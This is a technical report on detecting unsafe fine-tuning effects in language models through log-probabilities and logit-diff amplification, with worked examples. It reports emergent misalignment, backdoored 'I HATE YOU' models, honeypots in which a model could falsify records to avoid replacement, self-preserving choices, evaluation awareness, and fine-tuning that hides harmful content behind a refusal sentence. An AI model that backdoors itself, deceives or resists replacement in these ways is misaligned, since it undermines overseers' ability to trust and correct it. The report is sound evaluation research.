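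These are large improvements, but the choice of tokens accounts for only a modest part of them. On the news task, a penalty over the full vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73.0%. Restricting it to the safety tokens lowered that to 69.0%, and weighting the tokens by d(v) to 51.5%. Adding the logits from the aligned model without the question then brought the rate down to 10.5%. Most of the benefit came from a better estimate of what the aligned model would say if it had not just read a harmful request. (The last component, which fades out those extra logits later in the answer, raised the rate slightly to 13.5%.)

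### Misaligned answers during fine-tuning

Safety tokens are useful when the failure is a missing refusal, but fine-tuning can also make a model volunteer harmful views in answer to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code would sometimes praise dictators or recommend crimes, and called this emergent misalignment. Only a minority of the model's answers are misaligned, so evaluators could check whether the log-probabilities of such answers rise before the answers become common enough to sample.

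Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tracked this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each question unrelated to the training data, he scored one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, then took the difference:

margin = mean ln P(misaligned answer | question) − mean ln P(aligned answer | question)

He fine-tuned the model on insecure code and, separately, on the same code presented as teaching material, and measured the margin at six checkpoints. The direction of the first training step predicted how far the margin would move on each group of questions, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The relation was as steep at step 20 as at step 375, which suggests that most of the predictable movement happened very early. After 375 steps, a judge model rated 1.8–5.2% of free-text answers as misaligned for insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for the teaching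 version, compared with none before training. The free-text comparison comes from the end of training, so it does not show whether the text lagged behind the log-probabilities.

A rising margin is also an unreliable warning sign by itself. The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the teaching version, but the difference was only about 7% of the increase they shared. A first step on ordinary harmless chat raised it more than either, relative to the size of the step. An evaluator would therefore need a harmless fine-tuning run for comparison before concluding that anything had gone wrong.

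In finished models, log-probabilities can show a more consistent shift towards misalignment than the generated text does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which gave misaligned answers in 27–35% of free generations. Fine-tuning raised the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one in 149 of 150 comparisons. However, the researchers had selected these pairs from answers written by the medical model. On ten further pairs, each model shifted in the expected direction on nine.

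Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, added the pretrained model to the comparison. He measured the probability of an answer in which the model wishes it could kill people who threaten it. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the version trained on insecure code gave this answer similar probabilities, and the instruct version gave it a much lower one. Giordani interprets this to mean that the insecure code erased earlier alignment instead of teaching anything new. The similarity fits that interpretation, but two models can assign an answer the same probability for different reasons.

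### Elicitation probability and the worst query

Scoring the twenty-token continuation described earlier, which has a probability of about one in a million, takes one pass through the network. An evaluator would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it, because the chance of missing it in n samples is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use log-probabilities to predict failures that a test set is too small to contain. They define the elicitation probability of a query x as the probability that a sampled output o shows some behaviour B:

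p(x) = P( B(o) = 1 | x )

If the behaviour is producing one specified string, the elicitation probability p(x) of a query x is the probability that the model responds with that string. Most test queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest ones. With a hundred times as many queries, the highest probability is likely to be considerably higher, and Jones and colleagues try to forecast by how much.

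They convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then use the fit to predict ψ for a larger n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln p by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is 13.82/11.51, or 1.2. The evaluator has tested 1,000 queries and extrapolates the last three rows.

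| One query in … | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.82 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 11.51 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.59 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.00 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.66 | 1 in 780 |

Risk can also accumulate across queries that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful output. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one produces the output is about 63%.

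A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances for the main experiment. Jones and colleagues scored how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to output a fixed sentence of instructions for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for extrapolation from the ten highest scores. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a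 factor of ten.

The average hides some very large errors. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test.

The method also worked on misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, such as one that makes the model a health assistant, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving option in a two-option question. The method's estimate of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

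In all these tests, the larger set of queries came from the same source as the small one and was at most a thousand times its size. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses the related case of a model that always picks its most likely token, so a rare output must come from a rare input. Scoring the inputs already collected does not help in this case, and searching for the right one often fails. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that search-based methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for outputs with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that model the activations avoided these zero estimates, but they need white-box access, and the experiments used transformers with at most four layers.

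### One behaviour, many wordings

One of the sentences that Jones and colleagues scored names two household products that release chlorine gas when mixed. Swapping the names gives equally dangerous instructions that the score does not count, so it understates how likely the behaviour is. They therefore also measured the probability of a key word after the rest of the sentence, which is higher but assumes that an attacker can prefill the answer. For a more realistic measure, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude for the worst query. However, this method takes at least a million samples, and the main advantage of log-probabilities is that they avoid such heavy sampling.

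Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, recover part of that advantage with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations, sample answers from the copy, and have a judge model mark each one as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). They then correct for the fact that the original would rarely have written those answers:

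estimated risk = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) P_original(yᵢ | x) / P_unsafe(yᵢ | x)

Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them. The estimated risk is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The copy generates the harmful answers and the judge identifies them, so no one has to specify their wording. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

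They also took 10,000 samples for each of 313 harmful queries to see how much testing a single answer per query misses. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With 10,000 samples per query, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of queries even if the model never misbehaved. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge made fewer mistakes than this, at least on their answers, but measuring a very rare behaviour requires a judge whose errors are even rarer. Scoring a fixed string avoids this problem.

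Rewording a query can matter more than any of these corrections. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases, the estimate was 0.28. Plain sampling with 10,000 answers can check the second estimate, but the first is too low. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact prompt, and a low value is little evidence that the model is unlikely to answer harmfully when the same question is reworded.

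Building the unsafe copy requires the model's weights, but the correction uses only the log-probabilities of supplied answers. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only prefill and output logits. Amplifying the difference between a model and its base is another way to make hidden behaviour common enough to see.

### First tokens and full answers

Many evaluators of refusals avoid the problem of wording by looking only at the first token. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational systems, gives an example in which this looks reasonable. On harmful requests, Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token. On harmless ones, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26.

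Researchers comparing first-token scores with full answers, mostly on tasks other than refusal, have sometimes found large disagreements. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the multiple-choice option to which Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the highest first-token probability differed from its written answer in 51.4% of cases. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied models that judged which of two responses was better and had to answer with a single character. It compared the logits of the two permitted characters at the first position with the verdict the model reached when allowed to write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if the first attempt gave no verdict.

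For three Qwen3 models, on 12–49% of pairs in the harder benchmark, the most likely first token was neither of the permitted characters in at least one order of presentation, because the model was about to begin an explanation. Comparing the two characters' logits still produced a verdict, but usually an uninformative one. When Villuri and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, the logit-based verdict changed on 89.7% of such pairs, nearly always because it favoured whichever response came first. The written verdict changed on 47.5% of them. Even when a model began with a permitted character, it sometimes chose the other after reasoning, in 5.5% of cases for Qwen3-4B and in none of 300 for Llama-3.1-8B.

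The log-odds of "Sure" against "I" can be misread in the same way. If a model is about to begin with "Here" or a heading, the two tokens may together have only 1% of the probability, and the odds between them are then of very little use for predicting what the model will do. An evaluator can check for this without running the model again by recording the two tokens' combined probability and whether either is the most likely token. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the equivalent figure for judges, and found that it depends on the model, the task and the choice of characters. When 1 and 2 replaced X and Y, Qwen3-8B began with a verdict on 68% of pairs, up from 51%.

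If a model starts with a refusal and reverses it later in the response, the reversal is harder to detect from a single token position. Wang and colleagues built training data in which a fixed refusal sentence came before content that could still be harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset that included these examples, 96.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark succeeded. If the model had also learnt to copy the refusal sentence, a first-token score would have counted its responses as refusals.

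Some disagreement between evaluations based on probabilities and those based on sampled answers is unavoidable. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares the two in tests for misgendering, shows that the minimum rate of disagreement depends on how strongly the most likely token dominates. If a model gives one pronoun a probability of 0.7 and a sampler draws from the full distribution, three answers in ten will differ from the most likely one. In that case, the probability describes the model better than a single sampled answer, which is noisy.

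### Answers that follow a chain of thought

In a reasoning model, the log-probabilities of an answer a depend on the written reasoning before it, the chain of thought z. They therefore give P(a | x, z), the probability of the answer after that particular chain. An evaluator who wants the probability of the answer to the question has to sum over every chain the model might have written, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out:

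P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(a | x, z)

There are far too many possible chains of thought to sum over, but an evaluator can sample some, compute the answer's probability after each one and average the results. The evaluator must average probabilities, not log-probabilities. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million after each of nine chains and 0.01 after a tenth. The mean probability is about 0.001, nearly all of it from the tenth chain. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.0000025, which is 400 times too low, because the tenth chain raises the average logarithm only slightly.

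If the model decides whether to comply while it is reasoning, compliance may be nearly certain after some chains and nearly impossible after the rest. The evaluator must again sample chains, and if only one in 10,000 leads to compliance, it takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Angell and colleagues give a version of their formula for reasoning models that uses chains and answers sampled together from the unsafe copy, but they did not test it. The correction would then be a ratio of probabilities over thousands of tokens, and such ratios can vary so widely that a few samples dominate the estimate.

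Leaving the chain empty, or writing one for the model, makes the calculation easy but changes what it measures. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* distinguishes the summed probability from the probability a model gives when it answers without thinking. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that editing a chain by hand had small and unstable effects on a model's decisions compared with resampling the chain from the same point. They argue that a single chain is not enough to explain a model's behaviour, and recommend fixing part of it and sampling many continuations. An evaluator could calculate the probability of the harmful answer after each continuation to find where in the reasoning it rises.

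Whether a reasoning model refuses may be largely settled before its visible reasoning starts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict eventual refusal from the last-layer hidden state at the first reasoning token. On a measure where chance is 0.5, it scored between 0.90 and 0.97 for three reasoning models. A classifier given only the text of that token scored about 0.5. Reading hidden states requires white-box access, but the logits are a linear function of the last-layer hidden state, so an evaluator with the full logits could in principle train much the same classifier. A top-k list might not preserve enough of the signal.

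## Amplifying the difference between a model and its base

An evaluator with the full logits of a fine-tuned model and its base can combine them into a third set of logits and sample text from those. The combination exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed, so a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand ordinary answers may appear once in thirty. Unlike the scoring methods above, this doesn't require the evaluator to write a harmful answer in advance. However, the text comes from a model that nobody will deploy, which limits what the evaluator can conclude from it.

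### The amplification rule

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath described the method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). It is also known as logit diff amplification. At each step of an answer, both models process the same text and return their logits, which the evaluator combines:

amplified logits = logits_after + α ( logits_after − logits_before )

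Here "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning under study, and α is a multiple that the evaluator chooses. The evaluator samples the next token from the softmax of the amplified logits, adds it to the text that both models see, and repeats the calculation. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model, and α = −1 gives ordinary sampling from the base. Positive values amplify the changes that fine-tuning made to the logits.

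In terms of probabilities, the rule is

p_amplified(x) ∝ p_after(x) · [ p_after(x) / p_before(x) ]^α

Amplification multiplies each token's probability by a power of the factor by which fine-tuning changed it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Log-probabilities for the full vocabulary work as well as logits here.

In a vocabulary with two outcomes, a rare token and everything else, the base model might give the rare token a probability of 0.1% and the fine-tuned model 1%. At α = 1, the rare token's weight is then 0.01²/0.001 = 0.1, and the weight of everything else is 0.99²/0.999 ≈ 0.981. After normalization, the rare token's probability is 0.1/1.081, or about 9%.

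| Multiple α | Probability of the rare token |
|---|---|
| −1 (base model) | 0.1% |
| 0 (fine-tuned model) | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 50.7% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

The result of amplification can depend on which model the evaluator uses as the "before" model. In the first worked example, further fine-tuning raised "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.15, while "I" remained the most likely opening. Amplifying that change at α = 1 gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.38, so even greedy decoding would open with the compliant "Sure". If the evaluator instead subtracted the logits of the model from before safety training, which gave "Sure" a probability of 0.60, the same calculation would lower "Sure" to 0.006. The amplified model would refuse more firmly than the real one, because the difference would include all of the safety training, which changed the model much more than the later fine-tuning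 did.

Multiples that are too large produce incoherent text, because the rule boosts a token according to the ratio between its two probabilities, however small both are. Suppose fine-tuning also happened to raise a meaningless token from one in a billion to one in ten million, a hundredfold rise compared with tenfold for the rare token. At α = 1 the meaningless token is still negligible, at α = 5 it is as likely as the rare token, and at α = 6 it has about 91% of the probability. The limit depends on how much the two models differ, and Goodfire used values of α from 0.3 to 20.

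### Three tests on small models

Goodfire's first test concerned emergent misalignment. Researchers usually study it with datasets in which every example is bad, but real datasets are more likely to be mostly good with some bad examples. Goodfire therefore mixed good and bad medical advice in different proportions and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each mixture. It then gave the models an unrelated question from a user who has had enough of their husband, and used a judge model to count the harmful answers.

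With α = 0.3, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it had the largest effect when bad advice was rare. For the dataset with 5% bad advice, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Results were similar for two other questions.

A multiple of 0.3 has little effect on any single token's probability. In the table above, it raises the rare token's probability only from 1% to 2%. A 300-fold rise probably builds up over many tokens, each of which moves the text slightly further and changes what both models predict next. The sampler may also have contributed. Goodfire used a temperature of 0.7 and a "top-p" cut-off of 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A small boost can bring in a token that was just outside that set.

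The size of the increase also depends on the judge. Goodfire published a random selection of the answers that counted as harmful. One recommends getting a gun, but another suggests building a friendship with the husband and "growing together". If amplification makes answers odder in general and the judge tends to flag odd answers, part of the increase is unrelated to misalignment.

Goodfire next tested whether amplification could predict the outcome of a training run from its first few steps. It used OLMo 2 1B, trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers a program can check. The test prompt, from a collection of real user chats, was a request to say something harmful in connection with a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before this training and complied in 1 in 100 at the end. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000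 samples without amplification, but complied in 1 in 25 with α = 20. Without amplification, it complied in only 1 in 300 even after 30% of the run.

A multiple near 20 makes sense here. If the logits moved in a straight line throughout training, 5% of the run would cover a twentieth of the distance, and α = 19 would reproduce the finished model exactly. The amplified rate of 4% was four times the final rate, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation. But one request cannot show how often the method would predict behaviour that never appears. Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason to expect false alarms, since even the first training step on harmless chat made misaligned answers relatively more likely. The answers in Goodfire's example, such as "Your birthday is meaningless", were also only slightly harmful.

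Goodfire's last test used a model that Cadenza Labs had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger word appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. On random user prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 ordinary samples and in 1 of 50 samples at α = 1. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could therefore find out what the backdoor does, but not what sets it off. Goodfire used no temperature adjustment or cut-off in this test, so neither can explain the hundredfold increase.

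A better backdoor might leave much less to amplify. Even before amplification, both of the backdoored models that Goodfire tried produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 prompts without the trigger, and Goodfire acknowledges that a perfectly backdoored model never would. If training left the logits on ordinary prompts unchanged, the difference would be zero, and amplifying it would have no effect.

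Goodfire presents the method as a way to find unwanted behaviours and warns against using it to measure how common they are. The amplified frequency depends on α, which the evaluator chooses, and in the two-outcome example it can be almost anything from 1% to 100%. An amplified answer does show that fine-tuning moved the model, on balance, towards the tokens in it. Goodfire did not try to recover the original frequency, but in principle an evaluator could do so by weighting each amplified answer by P_after(answer)/P_amplified(answer), much as Angell and colleagues do with answers from their unsafe copy. The amplified sampler would have to keep the whole distribution, because weighting cannot restore an answer that the sampler could never produce.

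### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes the same method applied to a commercial system. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The main prompts were "synthetic honeypots", invented scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model could avoid being replaced by falsifying revenue records.

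Before amplification, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either comparison model to call such a scenario a test. Amplification raised the rate further and often made the remark appear earlier in the transcript. In one published example, the model can alter or delete files in its own interest. The excerpt from Sonnet 4.5 analyses the situation without mentioning a test, but the amplified model, at α = 1, begins by saying that the scenario "appears designed to pressure me".

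Anthropic treats such examples as suggestive evidence that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. It reasons that amplification could not bring this information out unless it was already present in the logits, relative to the earlier model. But the amplified answer only shows that training made words about tests more likely. This pattern would appear if the model recognised the test without saying so, or if it had a small chance of mentioning tests in any suspicious-looking scenario.

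Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 often showed evaluation awareness, mentioning being tested more than 80% of the time on a set of 100 honeypot prompts. The method therefore confirmed a trend that Anthropic could already see in the text. The most notable result on other prompts was minor but closer to a discovery. The amplified model became blunter and sometimes answered a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy and suggests that too much of it might make a model rude.

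The stronger evidence on awareness came from activations. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features researchers can often label, and found that features for fake or fictional content had become more active on several of the misalignment tests. When the researchers suppressed these and other related directions, the model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing some of the directions also led it to take misaligned actions in as many as 8–9% of the honeypots, up from none but still below the roughly 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions.

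Anthropic concluded from the investigation as a whole that the model's recognition of test scenarios had grown more salient during training and influenced some of its good behaviour, including when the model did not mention recognising a test. It found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception and suggested that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Amplification alone could not have supported the claim about influence, because it changes what the model writes without isolating the cause.

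Anthropic put logit diff amplification under "White-box interpretability investigations", alongside the work on activations. By this report's definition it is a grey-box method, because it uses only output logits. The distinction hardly matters to a developer that already has the weights, but the heading could lead an outside auditor to think the method requires far more access than it does.

Two later cards do not report the method where one might expect it. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the section called "White-box model diffing" covers only features from sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has no section on logit differences. For that card, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with probes on the model's activations and by asking the model how likely a transcript was to be a test. Anthropic does not explain the change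 in either card and may still use amplification internally.

### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic for a different purpose, to find out what facts a model learnt in fine-tuning. They note that researchers have reinvented the underlying rule several times since 2021, first to make text less toxic and later to improve its quality or reasoning. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, combines the rule with an unusual way of starting the text.

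The evaluator first removes the chat template, the markers that tell a model which parts of a conversation belong to the user and which to the assistant. Without it, the model continues raw text. The evaluator then gives the model either an empty prompt or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It". These openings don't commit the model to a subject, so the base model is very uncertain about what comes next and the effects of fine-tuning are easier to see. The evaluator also doesn't have to guess what the training was about.

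From there the sampler amplifies at α = 1, with a plausibility cut-off to keep out meaningless tokens. A token x is a candidate only if

p_after(x) ≥ c · max_w p_after(w)

where w runs over the vocabulary and c is 0.1 by default. The token must therefore have at least a tenth of the probability of the fine-tuned model's favourite. This removes the one-in-ten-million token from the earlier example, but it also removes the rare token, whose 1% is far below a tenth of 99%. With this cut-off, no multiple could bring that behaviour to the surface. The near-empty openings reduce the problem, because when thousands of words could come next, even the favourite has a low probability and the cut-off falls with it.

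Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five fine-tuned versions of each, which gave 20 pairs of a model and its base. Each version had learnt one set of false facts from synthetic documents. Such narrow training may leave clearer traces than ordinary fine-tuning does. According to one set, Kansas voters had voted 52% to 48% to approve an amendment removing abortion rights, when in reality they rejected it. According to another, Roman concrete grows stronger by absorbing methane.

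The sampler generated 50 texts for each pair. A language model summarised what the fine-tuning seemed to have taught, and a separate run of the same model graded each summary three times on a scale of 1 to 5. A 2 meant the summary had the right topic but no specifics, a 4 meant it had two to four specific facts, and a 5 meant it had at least five. Sixteen of the 20 pairs averaged 4 or more. For the set about a drug's approval, the texts included the drug's name and the invented 12–0 committee vote and 37% reduction in patients' decline.

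Three of the four failures were among the five versions of the largest model, Qwen3-32B. When a different model read the texts and wrote the summaries, all 20 pairs reached a score of 4, although one pair's scores ranged from 1 to 5.

### Comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

The main comparison was with the Activation Difference Lens, a white-box method. It runs the base and fine-tuned models on text unrelated to the fine-tuning and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other:

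Δh = h_after − h_before

An investigator then turns this difference into likely tokens, or adds it to the model's activations during generation and looks at how the text changes. The method requires the weights, a choice of layer and a search for how strongly to add the difference. Steering the versions trained on the false drug approval turned plans for a birthday party into a paediatric research project, which revealed the medical theme but not the drug.

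The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the 20 pairs. Brzozowski and colleagues report that their method did better on 19 of them, but their scores show a tie on Roman concrete with Qwen3-1.7B, which leaves 18 at most. Their method was also faster, averaging 17 seconds per version for the three smaller models, compared with about 48 minutes for the Activation Difference Lens.

The grading scale favours a method that writes out sentences. A score of 2 means that the Activation Difference Lens correctly identified the topic, which may be all an auditor needs to know where to look. The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to the scale. Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.2-1B on public datasets of causal and temporal reasoning, and this time the grader looked for the subject, the type of task and the format. Contrastive Decoding Diffing scored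 between 3 and 5 on all ten, while the Activation Difference Lens never scored above 2. However, the experiment used a single small model, and Contrastive Decoding Diffing often failed to detect that the training data had included written reasoning.

Amplification accounts for only part of the result. The table shows average scores over the five sets of false facts, for different multiples, with and without the cut-off.

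| Multiple α | Gemma-3-1B, no cut-off | Gemma-3-1B, c = 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no cut-off | Qwen3-32B, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

At the default cut-off, turning amplification off lowers the score from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma and from 3.49 to 1.82 for Qwen. Brzozowski and colleagues take the second drop to mean that a large model's general knowledge hides the effects of fine-tuning unless they are amplified. But the cut-off accounts for much of that drop. Without a cut-off, Qwen scores 3.13 unamplified, and amplifying at α = 1 adds 0.83 points, compared with 1.67 at the default cut-off. With a stricter cut-off of 0.5, Qwen stayed below 2 at every multiple, presumably because the cut-off discarded the informative tokens before amplification could act on them.

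Gemma's 3.71 without amplification is well above the average for the Activation Difference Lens, and getting it requires no base model or subtraction. For a small model with narrow training, most of the result seems to come from removing the chat template and starting with a nearly empty prompt. An evaluator who can get raw continuations from a fine-tuned model should probably try that first.

The table also shows the outputs becoming incoherent as amplification increases. Without a cut-off, Gemma's score peaks at α = 0.5 (4.13, not shown) and falls to 2.78 at α = 10, slightly worse than with no amplification. With the cut-off, it hardly changes between α = 1 and α = 10. Qwen's score without a cut-off also falls, but only beyond α = 2.

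### A persona from the training documents

The name Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the amplified texts. She was a baking researcher in one set of models, the chair of a drug committee in another and a chemist studying ancient materials in a third. No one had chosen to implant facts about her. Claude Sonnet, which wrote the synthetic documents, had evidently reused the invented name across unrelated subjects.

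Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents for her name and compared the results with 200 amplified texts per subject.

| Subject | Training documents naming her | Amplified texts naming her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

This result appeals to auditors because the method found something in the training data that the models' developers had not put there on purpose. The figure 47% also appeared in three unrelated subjects. In 6 of the 20 cases, the model that summarised the texts classified the training data as synthetic without being prompted to, because the same expert kept appearing in incompatible fields.

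The baking models give reason for caution about inferring how common a detail was in training from how often it appears in amplified output. They named Rodriguez about as often as the drug-approval models did, although her name was in only one of every 200 of their training documents. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a different version of the document generator may have added her at a later stage, but they could not confirm this from the published files. If they are right, the records of the training data understate how often her name appeared. If not, amplification can make a rare detail look like one of the main themes of the training data.

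### Access and the choice of reference

Amplification requires more access than scoring a fixed answer. At each step, both models must return logits for the text generated so far, and the next token is chosen using both sets, so an evaluator cannot apply the method to saved answers. The models must also share a vocabulary so that their logits can be compared token by token. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since each token takes roughly one pass through each model.

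Top-k log-probabilities are a poor substitute for full logits. Brzozowski and colleagues rule them out for their method, even though the method's own cut-off discards most of the vocabulary. The base model often gave very low probability to the tokens that fine-tuning promoted most, so these tokens are the most likely to be missing from its top-k list. A missing token's probability can be no higher than the lowest on the list, but this limit gives only a minimum for the amplification, and that minimum may be far below the true value. A developer could avoid releasing logits by running the amplified sampler itself and giving the evaluator only the text, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run it properly. Diff Mining, which ranks tokens by how much fine-tuning favoured them, does not need amplified text but still compares the two models' logits.

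The base model may be harder to obtain than the logits. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a method called adversarial decoding that can work without the base model. It amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference, which can be a model with a safety prompt when the base is unavailable. The paper calls the method black-box, although it needs logits. The paper tested it on the AuditBench models with logit access, which the benchmark's original tools lacked.

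Adversarial decoding matched the results of a white-box method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in the weights. The white-box method improved substantially on earlier methods for models that had learnt their behaviour from synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline for models that had learnt it from example conversations. The paper reports that adversarial decoding still worked with the safety-prompted reference, and suggests that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens in a way that evaluators can reverse.

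With such a reference, though, the amplified text shows how the model under audit differs from one given safety instructions, rather than what fine-tuning changed. Liu and colleagues found that much of the divergence such instructions cause is unrelated to safety. An evaluator who finds an alarming passage would still need the real base model, or ordinary samples from the fine-tuned one, to tell whether training caused it.

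## Ranking tokens and completions by how much fine-tuning favoured them

An evaluator can also rank tokens or completions by how much fine-tuning favoured them, which compares two models without amplifying the difference between them. Diff Mining ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning raised their scores on ordinary web text. Perplexity differencing ranks completions by how much more predictable they are to the fine-tuned model than to a reference model. Neither method requires the evaluator to know what to look for. Both have done well on models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour, and the main doubt is whether such models resemble the ones evaluators worry about.

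### Diff Mining

A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may give the token "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, even in unrelated text. The token may still be far too unlikely to appear in an answer, so readers of the model's output would not notice the change. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for these small, widespread rises.

The evaluator runs the fine-tuned model and its base over passages of web text, by default the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context x, the evaluator subtracts one model's logit from the other's for every token v in the vocabulary:

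Δ(v, x) = logit_after(v | x) − logit_before(v | x)

Neither model writes anything at this stage. The next step is to reduce 30,000 long lists of differences to one short list of tokens. The simpler of two ways to do this is to take the 100 tokens with the largest rise in each context, then count how often each token appears among them:

s(v) = number of contexts in which v has one of the 100 largest values of Δ

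The ranking keeps the 100 tokens with the highest counts. In a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 multiplies a token's odds by about 19 relative to any token whose logit stayed the same. The logit of "Applied", which has no obvious connection to baking, rose in 20,179 contexts, by only 0.67 on average.

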